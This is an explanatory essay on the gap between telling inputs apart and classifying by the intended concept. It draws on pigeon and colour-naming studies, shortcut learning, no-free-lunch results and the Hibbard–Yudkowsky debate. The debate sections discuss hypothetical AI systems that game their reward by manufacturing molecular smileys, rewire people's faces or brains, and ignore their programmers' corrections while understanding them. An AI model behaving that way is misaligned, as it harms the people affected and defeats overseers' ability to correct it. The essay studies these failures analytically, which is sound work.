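# Why the ability to tell inputs apart does not fix the concept a learned system classifies by

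## What is the difference between telling things apart and classifying them by a concept?

Classification means sorting things into kinds. In machine learning, a classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "spam". Engineers seldom write out the test the program applies. They collect examples, label each one correctly, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its labels match theirs. This leaves open what the program has learned, because each label shows how someone sorted one example but not why.

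Any classifier has to register differences between its inputs, but it can do so without sorting them as people intended. A librarian who can tell every book apart could still shelve them by author or by height, and being better at telling them apart would not determine which. *Discrimination* means responding differently, at some stage of processing, to two different inputs. A *classification rule* is the function from inputs to labels that a trained system actually computes, on all inputs and not only those in its training data. The *intended concept* is the rule that the people who supplied the labels would want applied, including to cases they have not labelled.

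### A classifier in two parts

Write f for the classification rule and cut it into two steps. The first step, φ, turns an input x into a *representation*, the internal activity that the input produces in the model. The second, g, turns that activity into a label:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) draw this distinction in *Category learning in deep neural networks* for a neural network, a program built from layers of simple units that pass numbers forward. An input produces activity in successive layers, ending with a "coding layer". One output cell per category then computes a function of the coding layer's activity, and the network assigns the input to the category with the largest output.

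For any two inputs a and b, if φ(a) = φ(b), then g receives the same value for both, so f(a) = f(b) and the system cannot label them differently. If φ(a) ≠ φ(b), the labels may differ or be the same. For example, someone who can tell a dachshund from a wolfhound may still call both of them dogs. A system must therefore be able to tell a and b apart to draw a boundary between them, but this ability does not determine which boundary it draws.

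The cut can be at any depth in the network. A difference that an early layer carries may be lost by a later one, and no g placed after that point can recover it. Representations may also be noisy, as in the model of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal. Two inputs are then more or less reliably separated by the activity, instead of being simply the same or different.

A world of four pictures is enough to see the gap. Each picture shows a triangle or a circle on a red or green ground. Let φ record both facts as numbers: c is +1 for red and −1 for green, and s is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle. All four pictures get different representations. Let g weigh the two numbers and answer "yes" when the total is positive:

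score = w_c · c + w_s · s

Suppose the learner sees only a red triangle, labelled "yes", and a green circle, labelled "no". The triangle scores w_c + w_s and the circle scores the negative of that, so any weights with a positive sum classify both correctly. The learner could therefore put all the weight on colour or all of it on shape.

| Picture | Seen in training | Label by colour | Label by shape |
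|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | yes | yes | yes |
| Green circle | yes | no | no |
| Red circle | no | yes | no |
| Green triangle | no | no | yes |

The red circle scores w_c − w_s, and the training pictures do not constrain the sign of that difference. The circle is a *conflict case*, an input on which two candidate rules give different labels. With real photographs, the training examples are consistent with far more than two rules.

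### Training and testing

Training a network on labelled examples means repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the labels and adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The network's *held-out accuracy* is the share of examples kept back from training that it labels correctly, and measuring it is a good way to catch a network that has only memorised its training examples. But held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. If every triangle in the collection is on red, so is every held-out triangle, and the colour rule and the shape rule both score 100 per cent. Inputs drawn from a different source or mixture are *out of distribution*, such as a new batch in which some circles are on red, or scans from a hospital that supplied no training data.

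If the engineers wanted triangles, colour is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not match the intended concept elsewhere. Whether a learner uses it depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads it to one rule rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Some of that bias comes from the form of g. For example, the weighted sum above can never output "yes" for both conflict cases, because their scores are always opposite. Some comes from the starting weights, or from which features φ makes prominent. A training procedure may also show *underspecification*, which means it can return many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs.

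To find out what a representation contains, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's internal activity. If the probe can predict a feature from that activity, the feature is *decodable*. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, recorded the internal states of language models on sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20, then trained a linear probe to predict from those states whether the number was below 10. But the researcher supplies the probe, and the model need not contain anything like it. In the four-picture world, shape is decodable whatever the weights are, even when w_s is zero and shape has no effect on any label. Decodability therefore differs from *feature reliance*, which is how much a model's output depends on a feature. *Feature attribution* methods are one attempt to measure reliance. They score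 each part of an input for its contribution to the output.

### Two pigeons and a red triangle

The four pictures are close to those in an experiment that the psychologist George S. Reynolds published in 1961. As Vila and Monroy (2015) recount in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*, Reynolds projected pictures onto a key that two pigeons could peck. Pecking earned a reward at irregular intervals while the key showed a white triangle on red, and earned nothing while it showed a white circle on green. Each display lasted three minutes. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the rewards and showed each part by itself: the triangle on black, the circle on black, plain red, and plain green.

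One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at the red, and both pecked little at the circle or the green. The same training had left one bird relying almost entirely on shape and the other almost entirely on colour, but their behaviour towards the training pictures would not have revealed this. Vila and Monroy point out that the experiment does not explain why the birds differed.

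In his other experiment, Reynolds added a lamp at the side. Under green light, pecking at triangles earned the reward, and under yellow light, pecking at red did. The pigeons came to respond to shape or color depending on the lamp. This makes it less likely that pigeons in general are bad at shapes, though the second bird may have been.

Two birds are a very small sample, and the later studies that Vila and Monroy review are less clear-cut. In 1970, Farthing and Hearst found pigeons more sensitive to colour than to shape. In 1976, Wilkie and Mason trained pigeons on a compound, then measured how quickly they learned to discriminate by each part separately, and found that both parts had affected the birds' learning. In 1979, Kendall and Mills laid an unrewarded shape over a rewarded colour, so that the two cues conflicted, and pecking fell. A bird that had learned nothing about the shape should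 have kept pecking as before. So a pigeon that ignores an isolated triangle may still have learned something about triangles. It could give shape a small weight that a test of one part at a time can miss.

Vila and Monroy also ran a version with four psychology students, who had to escape from a virtual Maya temple by clicking on a hidden spot. Two cues marked the spot, the right angle of a triangle and a purple glyph beside it. When tested on each cue alone, all four students relied more on the glyph. In a second experiment, the researchers changed a physical property of the glyphs, and geometry became the stronger cue. With so few people, the result only illustrates how a modest change in the materials can shift a learner from one adequate rule to another.

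### Dividing the same colours differently

Reynolds's two birds may have differed in eyesight. Studies of colour naming come closer to holding perception fixed, because people with normal colour vision share the same visual physiology and researchers can screen out everyone else.

In *Color categories are not universal* (2000), Roberson, Davies and Davidoff studied speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. The term *nol* roughly covers English green, blue and purple, while the neighbouring term *wor* covers yellow, orange, brown and the rest of green. The border between the two terms runs through the middle of English green, and the English border between blue and green lies inside *nol*.

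A follow-up study by Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues, *Color categories*, tested the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia whose language also has five basic colour terms. After screening for colour blindness, the researchers showed each participant three colour chips at a time and asked which two looked most alike, "in the way that brothers look like each other". They predicted that people would pair chips according to the borders in their own language. At the border between the Himba words *dumbu* and *burou*, Himba speakers made the predicted choice 76 per cent of the time. English speakers, who have no border there, did so 47 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Between blue and green, English speakers made more of the predicted pairings than Himba or Berinmo speakers. Although the Himba and Berinmo borders lie very close together on the colour chart, each group's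 choices followed its own border.

Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, replied to the Berinmo work with data from 110 unwritten languages. When speakers pointed to the best example of each colour word, their choices clustered near the English white, black, red, green, yellow and blue. A simple model that started from the Berinmo speakers' best examples, with one adjustable width for each of the five terms, assigned the correct Berinmo name to 90 per cent of the chips. Regier and colleagues conclude that the borders form around shared focal colours, while Roberson and colleagues had treated the best examples as by-products of the borders. Both sides accept that the borders vary. The clustering suggests that people share an inductive bias about colour that rules out most ways of dividing the chart but still leaves more than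 one possible.

### How categories act back on discrimination

Learning a category can change φ, which has so far been treated as a fixed set of differences for g to use. *Categorical perception* is the finding that people tell two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of a category border than when they are equally far apart within one category.

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers a blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two matched it. When the lower two were close in shade, Russian speakers answered faster if the colours fell on opposite sides of their border between *goluboy* and *siniy* (1,164 milliseconds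 on average) than if they fell on the same side (1,288 milliseconds). English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers lost the advantage while silently rehearsing a string of digits, but kept it while remembering a visual pattern. Winawer and colleagues concluded that language affects the judgment as it is being made and has not permanently changed the visual system.

When English speakers in that study were asked to divide the blues into light and dark, they put the border in almost the same place as the Russian speakers, at 8.6 compared with 8.7 on a scale of twenty shades. They could tell the shades apart and classify them as light or dark when asked, but they weren't in the habit of doing so.

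The speed advantage is doubtful. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with 40 trials per colour pair instead of the original four. They found no advantage at the Russian border. In a second experiment, in Moscow, they found an advantage between light blue and green but again none between the two blues. They suspect that the original effect came from slow responses to the darkest shades, which all lie within one category. Their replication was not exact, because their monitor could display only 15 of the 20 shades, but their explanation is plausible, and the original result alone is not strong evidence.

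Several other studies they review support this. These studies found that the smallest colour difference people can detect does not shrink at category borders, though people sometimes react faster to plainly visible differences there. In *Category effects on colour discrimination*, Witzel reports a long series of experiments with carefully equated colours, in which category effects were robust only in speeded discrimination by untrained participants. For colour, then, categories seem to affect how readily people use a difference more than whether they can see it.

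The effect on φ is easier to measure in artificial networks, because researchers can read the internal activity directly. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes tests in which researchers generated series of inputs that changed smoothly from one category to another. After training, the networks represented neighbouring items further apart near the category boundary than within a category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derive this effect from the training objective. Noise in the representation causes the most errors near the boundary, where a small change can alter the label, so a network that minimises its errors spreads its representation out there and compresses it elsewhere. Training on labels therefore makes a network better at telling inputs apart near whatever boundary the labels set, even a badly chosen one.

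Stretching can also come from the format of a model's inputs, with no usable concept behind it. In all six language models that Cacioli tested, the internal states for numbers on either side of 10 were further apart than numerical distance alone would predict, and the same was true at 100. Yet the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not sort those numbers into the two categories when asked. Cacioli attributes the stretching to how the numbers are written, since 9 is one character long and 10 is two.

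## Would a sufficiently intelligent system classify as we intend?

Pigeons and small networks can sort by the wrong feature, but they are not very intelligent. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected an intelligent system to do better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought Hibbard misunderstood what intelligence does. They debated how a hypothetical machine would behave on public mailing lists, mostly in June 2006.

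### A machine rewarded by happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) sought a way to keep machines much more intelligent than people from harming humans. He distrusted written rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for some results and learns to behave in ways that bring more reward.

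In his plan, relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into a more intelligent machine as the source of its reward. The recogniser is a classifier, and the more intelligent machine would try to bring about whatever the recogniser labelled as happiness.

By May 2003 Yudkowsky was objecting that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a recogniser. Hibbard quoted these words back to him in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with them. A molecular smiley takes far less matter than a happy person, so if the recogniser counted both, the machine could earn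 far more reward by making smileys.

Hibbard (2006) answered on 5 June, in *Re: Two draft papers*, that a superintelligence would recognise expressions more accurately than any living person. He said Yudkowsky should not assume a version so poor that it "cannot make discriminations that are trivial to current humans". He also complained that the chapter went straight from his proposal to the failure of some US Army neural networks, which he had never suggested using.

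### The tanks and the clouds

The army networks come from a famous story, which *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) later retold. In that version, researchers wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. It labelled every held-out photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The held-out photographs had the same link between tanks and weather, so the test did not reveal the problem.

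Yudkowsky warned his readers that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. The writer Gwern Branwen collected about twenty versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They disagree on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the photos differed in cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. In the earliest printed version Branwen found, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in 1992, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment.

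The story probably began in the early 1960s, when Laveen Kanal and colleagues built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, another early computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had attended a talk on such a system about half a century before, and had suggested there that the network was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suggestion. Branwen guesses that the talk was about Kanal's work. If so, Fredkin may well have been wrong, because a report from that project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness.

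Branwen quotes a better-documented case than the tank story from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The trained classifier did surprisingly well, but Dietterich's team found that it was classifying by the bubbles rather than the insects. Branwen accepts that such failures happen but thinks the tank story exaggerates them. For example, modern image networks are unlikely to classify by overall brightness, because engineers routinely brighten and darken the training pictures.

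### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same title on 6 June, said that the trouble was general to learning from labelled examples. A network of galactic size would have made the same mistake about the tanks, and the mistake looks foolish only to someone who already has tanks in mind. His full argument is in a message of 12 June, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. To tell two pictures apart, a system needs only the pictures. They are different strings of ones and zeros, and comparing the strings is enough.
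2. A superintelligence can therefore tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person, and so can an ordinary neural network.
3. The class a picture belongs to is not in the picture. It carries no tag marking it as a good example, and there are enormously many ways to divide the same set of pictures.
4. Labelled examples supply some of the missing information, but more than one rule fits them, and rules that agree on the examples can disagree about things unlike any of them.
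5. Which of these rules a system adopts depends on how it learns, and its builders may not know which one it has adopted.
6. More computing power, or more intelligence, does not supply what is missing.
7. So a system's ability to tell smileys from smiles is no assurance that it will classify them as its builders would.

In the second step, Yudkowsky accepts everything Hibbard had said about perception. He illustrates the fourth step with two lists. The first is the training data, with three human smiles labelled positive and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. The second contains eighteen unlabelled items that the system meets after becoming a superintelligence. Some are of familiar kinds, but the list also includes galaxies, smileys and nanofactories (machines that build things at molecular scale).

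| Items in the second list | Classification the builders want | Another that fits the training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two human smiles | positive | positive |
| Three smileys | negative | positive |
| Dogs, cats, boats, galaxies, nanofactories | negative | negative |

The smileys are conflict cases, like the red circle in the world of four pictures. The first list contains no frowning people, so a rule that accepted any human face would fit it as well as a rule based on smiling. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky added four frowns to the negative examples, which excludes the any-face rule but still does not determine how to classify the smileys.

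Anyone who thought of smileys could add those too. Yudkowsky was more worried about cases that nobody thinks of, including some where people would have to work out their own answer. He gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman who went on breathing after catastrophic brain damage. A system could not learn from labelled pictures of living and dead people in Ancient Greece whether ending her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support and the question could not have influenced the labels.

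The first five steps are hard to dispute. The sixth is weaker because it holds only while the examples stay fixed, and a more intelligent system might find others. Yudkowsky included this condition when he wrote that a planet-sized network would fail in the same way "given the same examples".

The conclusion is also milder than some of what he said around it. He concludes only that the builders can't be sure the system will classify as they intend, but on 6 June he said he was arguing that Hibbard's proposal would destroy the world. To support that claim, he would have needed some reason to think that learners favour rules that include smileys. Counting the rules that fit does not show how likely a learner is to adopt each one.

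Yudkowsky also argued that a machine rewarded for positive classifications will search for the easiest thing to make that its recogniser accepts, however unusual that thing is. High average accuracy is therefore much less reassuring, because a recogniser could beat any human on ordinary faces and still fail on the few strange objects that the machine has a reason to build. In a 2011 paper quoted in Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Yudkowsky doubted that even a million training cases would exclude every smiley that such a machine could engineer.

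### Learning to agree with people

By this time Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition. In 2004 he had proposed two learning processes that run simultaneously. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first process defines it. In his second message, on 7 June, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticise this version, or at least to imagine a system that recognised people's emotions as accurately as any human and kept relearning as people changed.

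Yudkowsky replied that "recognise accurately" makes the classification sound like a feature of the data, and that "classify in the same way humans do" would be better. Hibbard accepted the new wording in his message of 15 June, where he also made his best argument. He argued that people constantly rely on classifying things as others do, or they would not know what anyone meant. A sufficiently intelligent system would learn to do the same if it learned classifications by being rewarded for agreeing with people. It could not match everyone on ambiguous cases, because people differ over them, but people almost all agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being.

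This addresses the weak step in Yudkowsky's argument. A system that can watch people, or ask them about smileys before it makes any, can get labels for cases its builders never imagined, and intelligence would help it do so. The research on colour words gives Hibbard some support, because it suggests that people share a bias about colour. People draw the borders between colours differently, but Hibbard's claim covered only the cases on which they agree.

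Hibbard also argued, less convincingly, that because reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence in humans, a superintelligence built on it would classify within the human range. But he used the term so broadly that it included evolution and the scientific method, and learners that fit such a broad description can have very little else in common. The Dreyfus brothers had earlier drawn a much stricter conclusion from the tank story. As Branwen quotes them, a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation to generalise as people do. That may be too strict, but Hibbard gave no reason to think that a reward signal alone would give a system human biases.

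The design then depends on the reward for agreement, and the system has to learn what counts as agreement. Yudkowsky had already raised this problem on 12 June. If the system learned to count anything that makes the sound of approval as agreement, tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" would qualify. Hibbard's 2004 design could make this worse, because it counts agreement only from those the system currently recognises as human. If the recogniser came to classify the speakers as human, their approval would count as evidence that the classification was correct.

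The plan could still work, because people can correct a learner while its mistakes are small, which the 2004 design allows and the hard-wired one did not. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that this correction would come too late. A young system cannot make molecular smileys, so it is never told that they are not smiles. Once it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers count for little against the reward from a galaxy of smileys. This is a problem for a system that learns only from the results of its own actions, but a system that asked about hypothetical cases and waited for the answer would avoid it.

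On 5 June Hibbard treated the ability to tell a smiley from a face as enough. By 15 June he thought the system also needed a reward for agreeing with people, which is the kind of additional information Yudkowsky said somebody had to supply. Hibbard may still have been right that supplying it is easier than Yudkowsky thought.

### Three ways to end up with smileys

Hibbard still called the scenario contradictory. In his public summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he objected that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple networks can learn the difference, which is true if they are trained on it.

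A machine could come to make smileys in at least three ways, and the contradiction affects only one of them. As before, let φ be the system's representation of an input. Let f be the rule that determines what earns reward, and h the system's best prediction of how people would label the same input.

| What has gone wrong | Can the system tell a smiley from a smile? | Does it predict that people would exclude the smiley? | Does the smiley earn reward? |
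|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot tell the cases apart | No: φ(smiley) = φ(smile) | No | Yes |
| It classifies them differently from us | Yes | No: h(smiley) = "smile" | Yes: f(smiley) = "smile" |
| It knows our classification but does not act on it | Yes | Yes: h(smiley) = "not a smile" | Yes: f(smiley) = "smile" |

The last column is the same in every row, so watching the machine make smileys would not show what had gone wrong. The remedies differ, though. Better perception helps only a system that cannot tell the cases apart. A system that is mistaken about how people classify needs more evidence about people. More evidence will not help a system that already predicts people's labels correctly, so somebody has to change what it acts on.

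Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, drew part of this distinction in a 2008 comment on *Magical Categories*. He thought intelligence required the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, which capture more than surface appearance, so a superintelligence would not confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. It might still try to turn the world into happy faces if that were its goal, and he agreed that such a goal was too shallow.

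Yudkowsky answered in the same thread that the issue was classification, not differentiation. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and each of these categories groups it with different things. Likewise, a superintelligence would see that the smile of someone with a badly burned face was unusual, but it could not infer from this whether to count the smile. He also thought Legg's point weakened Hibbard's plan, because a machine that got its reward from faces, and never confused them with happiness, would keep pursuing faces.

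Legg's point makes the problem smaller. If only a few good abstractions are close to the concept of a smile, the learner is choosing among those rather than among every possible way to divide the pictures. But the learner may still associate the reward with the wrong one.

### Knowing what people meant

In 2014, Loosemore made a new version of the charge of incoherence, aimed at a system that understands the objection to its plan. He imagined programmers telling an AI that a design error had led it to misread their intentions, and the AI replying that it did not care. He argued that such a system must treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he named the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Yet a superintelligence would know that its reasoning was fallible, because its probabilities could be wrong, its concepts might not match the world cleanly, and it would have to cut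 some searches short. Loosemore thought no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction. He expected the superintelligence to redesign itself to take many weak constraints into account at once, as he believed human minds do.

There is a contradiction if the system's goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is then evidence that it has gone wrong. But a system whose goal is to produce whatever f classifies as a smile can agree that the programmers meant something else. It can doubt its own reasoning to whatever degree Loosemore wants and still find no reason to stop. The redesign does not obviously help either, because a system that weighs many constraints at once still needs some of them to concern what people intended.

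Loosemore also suggested "checking code", which would compare the system's motives with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had considered this in his 2011 paper and worried that a system built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a system that had to check with them before acting would rewire them before checking. This is a good question, because checking is a step the system must take first, not a quantity to maximise, and rewiring people does not satisfy an instruction to ask them beforehand. But the protection would then depend on someone getting that instruction right, so intelligence alone would not provide it.

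In 2013 Rob Bensinger described a system of this kind as a genie that knows what people mean and doesn't care. In a comment on *Magical Categories*, he added that Legg and Loosemore were describing a finished superintelligence. Its builders might start with a lesser system that could program more capable successors before it could understand human values. They would have to choose that system's goals without a superintelligence's help. If they chose badly, its successors might understand the error perfectly and keep the goals anyway.

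A critic in the thread replied that this problem arises only if the builders isolate the system's goals from the rest of its development, and that a moral sense that developed with the system's other abilities should improve with them. The response was that engineers can reward progress in arithmetic because they understand arithmetic, but they have no comparable test for human values. Bensinger's order of events is also not inevitable, because developers train language models on large amounts of human writing before training them to behave in particular ways, so some understanding can come first. This is why Alex Turner's 2024 test on a language model is relevant to the dispute.

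### When the smiles are real

Hibbard later found a different fault in his 2001 proposal. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) wrote that it could lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. This could happen even if the recogniser identified human smiles perfectly, because the mistake is in rewarding smiles at all. Yudkowsky had already made the same objection in *Magical Categories*, where a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile wires people's faces into permanent smiles.

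Hibbard's remedy was to score possible futures by people's present values instead of their later ones. Let u(d, t, z) be the value that person d, as they are at time t, places on their life in a possible future z. His first formula averages u(d, later, z) over everyone, where "later" means after that future has arrived. The machine could raise this score by changing the people who give it. The corrected formula averages u(d, now, z), so changing people later does not change the values used to compute the score.

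The machine cannot show people every possible future, so it predicts their judgments using a statistical model of each person, learned from observing them. The remedy therefore depends on whether those predictions are accurate for unfamiliar futures.

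## Why do labelled examples and sharp perception leave the concept open?

Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard relied on the fact that more than one rule can fit a set of labelled examples. If a system can tell N inputs apart and has to label each one "yes" or "no", there are 2^N possible classification rules. If people have labelled m of the inputs, a rule that agrees with those labels can still give either answer for each of the other N−m inputs, so 2^(N−m) rules fit.

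### Eight kinds of object

Suppose objects vary in shape (round or square), colour (red or green) and texture (smooth or rough). All the objects labelled "yes" are round and red, and all those labelled "no" are square and green. Both groups include smooth and rough objects.

A system that cannot perceive texture can tell four kinds of object apart, by whether they are round and whether they are red. The labels cover two of these kinds, and a rule can classify each of the other two either way, so 2^(4−2) = 4 rules fit the labels. The system could classify as positive anything round, anything red, only things that are both, or anything that is either.

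A system that also perceives texture distinguishes eight kinds. The labels cover four of these, so 2^(8−4) = 16 rules fit the labels. These are the four old rules and twelve new ones that use texture. The table shows how the old rules and one of the new ones label the unlabelled kinds.

| Rule | Round, green, smooth | Round, green, rough | Square, red, smooth | Square, red, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
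| Shape | yes | yes | no | no |
| Colour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Both | no | no | no | no |
| Either | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shape if smooth, colour if rough | yes | no | no | yes |

Finer discrimination has therefore left four times as many rules to choose from. If every labelled object had been smooth, the labels would have covered only two of the eight kinds and left 64 rules. Perceiving texture is still necessary if the intended concept depends on texture, since the other system has no rule that does, but perceiving it doesn't help the system choose among the rules that fit the labels.

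Each newly labelled kind halves the number of remaining rules. With eight kinds, four more labels would leave only one rule. But for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, *Magical Categories* gives 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two classes. A learner with no preference among rules would need a label for every possible image.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner relying only on consistency with its examples can never classify anything it has not already seen. Eight of the sixteen surviving rules label a smooth, round, green object "yes" and the other eight label it "no". The same is true of every other unlabelled kind, so a vote among the rules always ends in a tie. Something other than the examples has to break the tie, and Mitchell called it "bias".

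### What learning theory guarantees

Trained classifiers often work well on new inputs, and mathematicians can prove that they will under certain conditions. These proofs belong to statistical learning theory. One of the simplest is a bound that Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use. Before seeing any data, give every rule h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to 1. Then draw n training examples independently from some distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

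R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here R̂(h) is the share of training examples that h labels wrongly. R(h), called the *risk*, is the probability that h mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The square root shrinks as the number of examples grows and is smaller for rules that started with more weight.

In the world of eight kinds there are 2^8 = 256 rules. If they all have equal weight, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the square root is about 0.065. So for at least 95 per cent of the training sets that someone might draw, any rule with no training errors will mislabel at most about 6.5 per cent of new objects from the same source.

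All sixteen surviving rules meet this guarantee, and the reason is in the definition of risk:

R(h) = Σ p(x) · [h(x) ≠ y(x)]

The sum runs over all inputs, where p(x) is the probability that the source produces x, and the bracket is 1 if h mislabels x and 0 otherwise. If the source never produces round green or square red objects, p(x) is zero for all of them, so mislabelling them adds nothing to the sum. All sixteen rules then have a risk of exactly zero, whichever one people had in mind.

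Rare conflict cases add very little to a rule's risk. If one object in a thousand is round and green or square and red, a rule that mislabels all of these and nothing else has a risk of only 0.1 per cent. The same rule would mislabel half the objects from a source where half are conflict cases. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which covers only objects from the original source.

### No free lunch

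The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are about inputs outside the training set. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 256 possible ways for tastiness to depend on kind. A learner tries six kinds and predicts whether the other two are tasty. There are four possible answers for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right under one answer, half right under two, and entirely wrong under the fourth, so its average error is one half.

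The general theorem is that every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on unseen inputs, when averaged uniformly over all the ways the labels could depend on the inputs. Engineers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which means testing each method on held-out parts of the training data and keeping the best. Keeping the worst method instead would give the same expected error under this uniform average.

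All of this follows from the uniform average, which treats the label of each unseen input as a coin flip, however many examples the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier paper by Rao and colleagues, who called this the definition of a universe "in which learning is impossible". Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to suppose that ours is such a universe. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he never advocated a uniform distribution. He uses it to compare algorithms, and he thinks that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another needs to explain which problems occur in the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is the one who needs to justify an assumption.

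Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on an average. Any algorithm that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, when people mean shape, a learner that always prefers colour will fail and one that prefers shape will succeed. They add that many standard algorithms don't work from data alone, because the user also tells them which rules to consider. This makes the bias explicit, and one can then ask whether the algorithm does as well as possible given that choice.

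### Ugly ducklings and grue emeralds

One natural rule is to give each new object the label of the labelled object it most resembles. But a round green object resembles the round red ones in shape and the square green ones in colour, so someone has to decide whether shape or colour counts for more. Counting all the shared properties might seem a neutral way to decide.

The theorem Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s, as Blumson states it in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, is that any two different things share the same number of predicates. (A predicate is a description that is true or false of a thing, such as "is white".) For example, there are 256 ways to divide the eight kinds of object (smooth or rough, red or green, ball or cube) into a "yes" class and a "no" class, and each gives one predicate, which is true of the kinds in the "yes" class. For any two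 kinds, 64 of these predicates are true of both, 64 of only the first, 64 of only the second, and 64 of neither. A smooth red ball therefore shares as many predicates with a rough green cube as with a rough red ball. Watanabe called this the *ugly duckling theorem*, because by this measure a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

The usual lesson is that some properties must count for more than others, but the theorem does not determine which ones.

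The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar problem through prediction. Choose some future time t. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and every one of them is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that people first examine after t. Goodman did not think that emeralds might turn out blue. He claimed that fit with past observations cannot explain why people are right to expect green ones, so an account of induction also has to say which predicates are fit for making predictions. (Saul Kripke later raised a related doubt about what people mean by their own words.)

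Grue's definition has two parts and mentions a time, but this doesn't rule it out, because green's definition can take the same form. Goodman also defined *bleen*, which swaps the colours, and someone who started with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen". The last rule in the table works the same way. Call it A, and let B be its opposite, colour if smooth and shape if rough. A system whose basic features were A and B would need a two-part definition for "round": A if smooth, B if rough. Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem in *Epistemological Relativity* that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

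Goodman's own solution was that people rely on predicates with a good record in past predictions, which "green" has and "grue" lacks. W. V. Quine added that natural selection would have favoured animals whose sense of similarity led them to expect the right things. Both ideas plausibly explain why people share a bias. A network trained on labelled photographs has no such history, although one trained on a lot of human writing may pick up some of it from the words people use.

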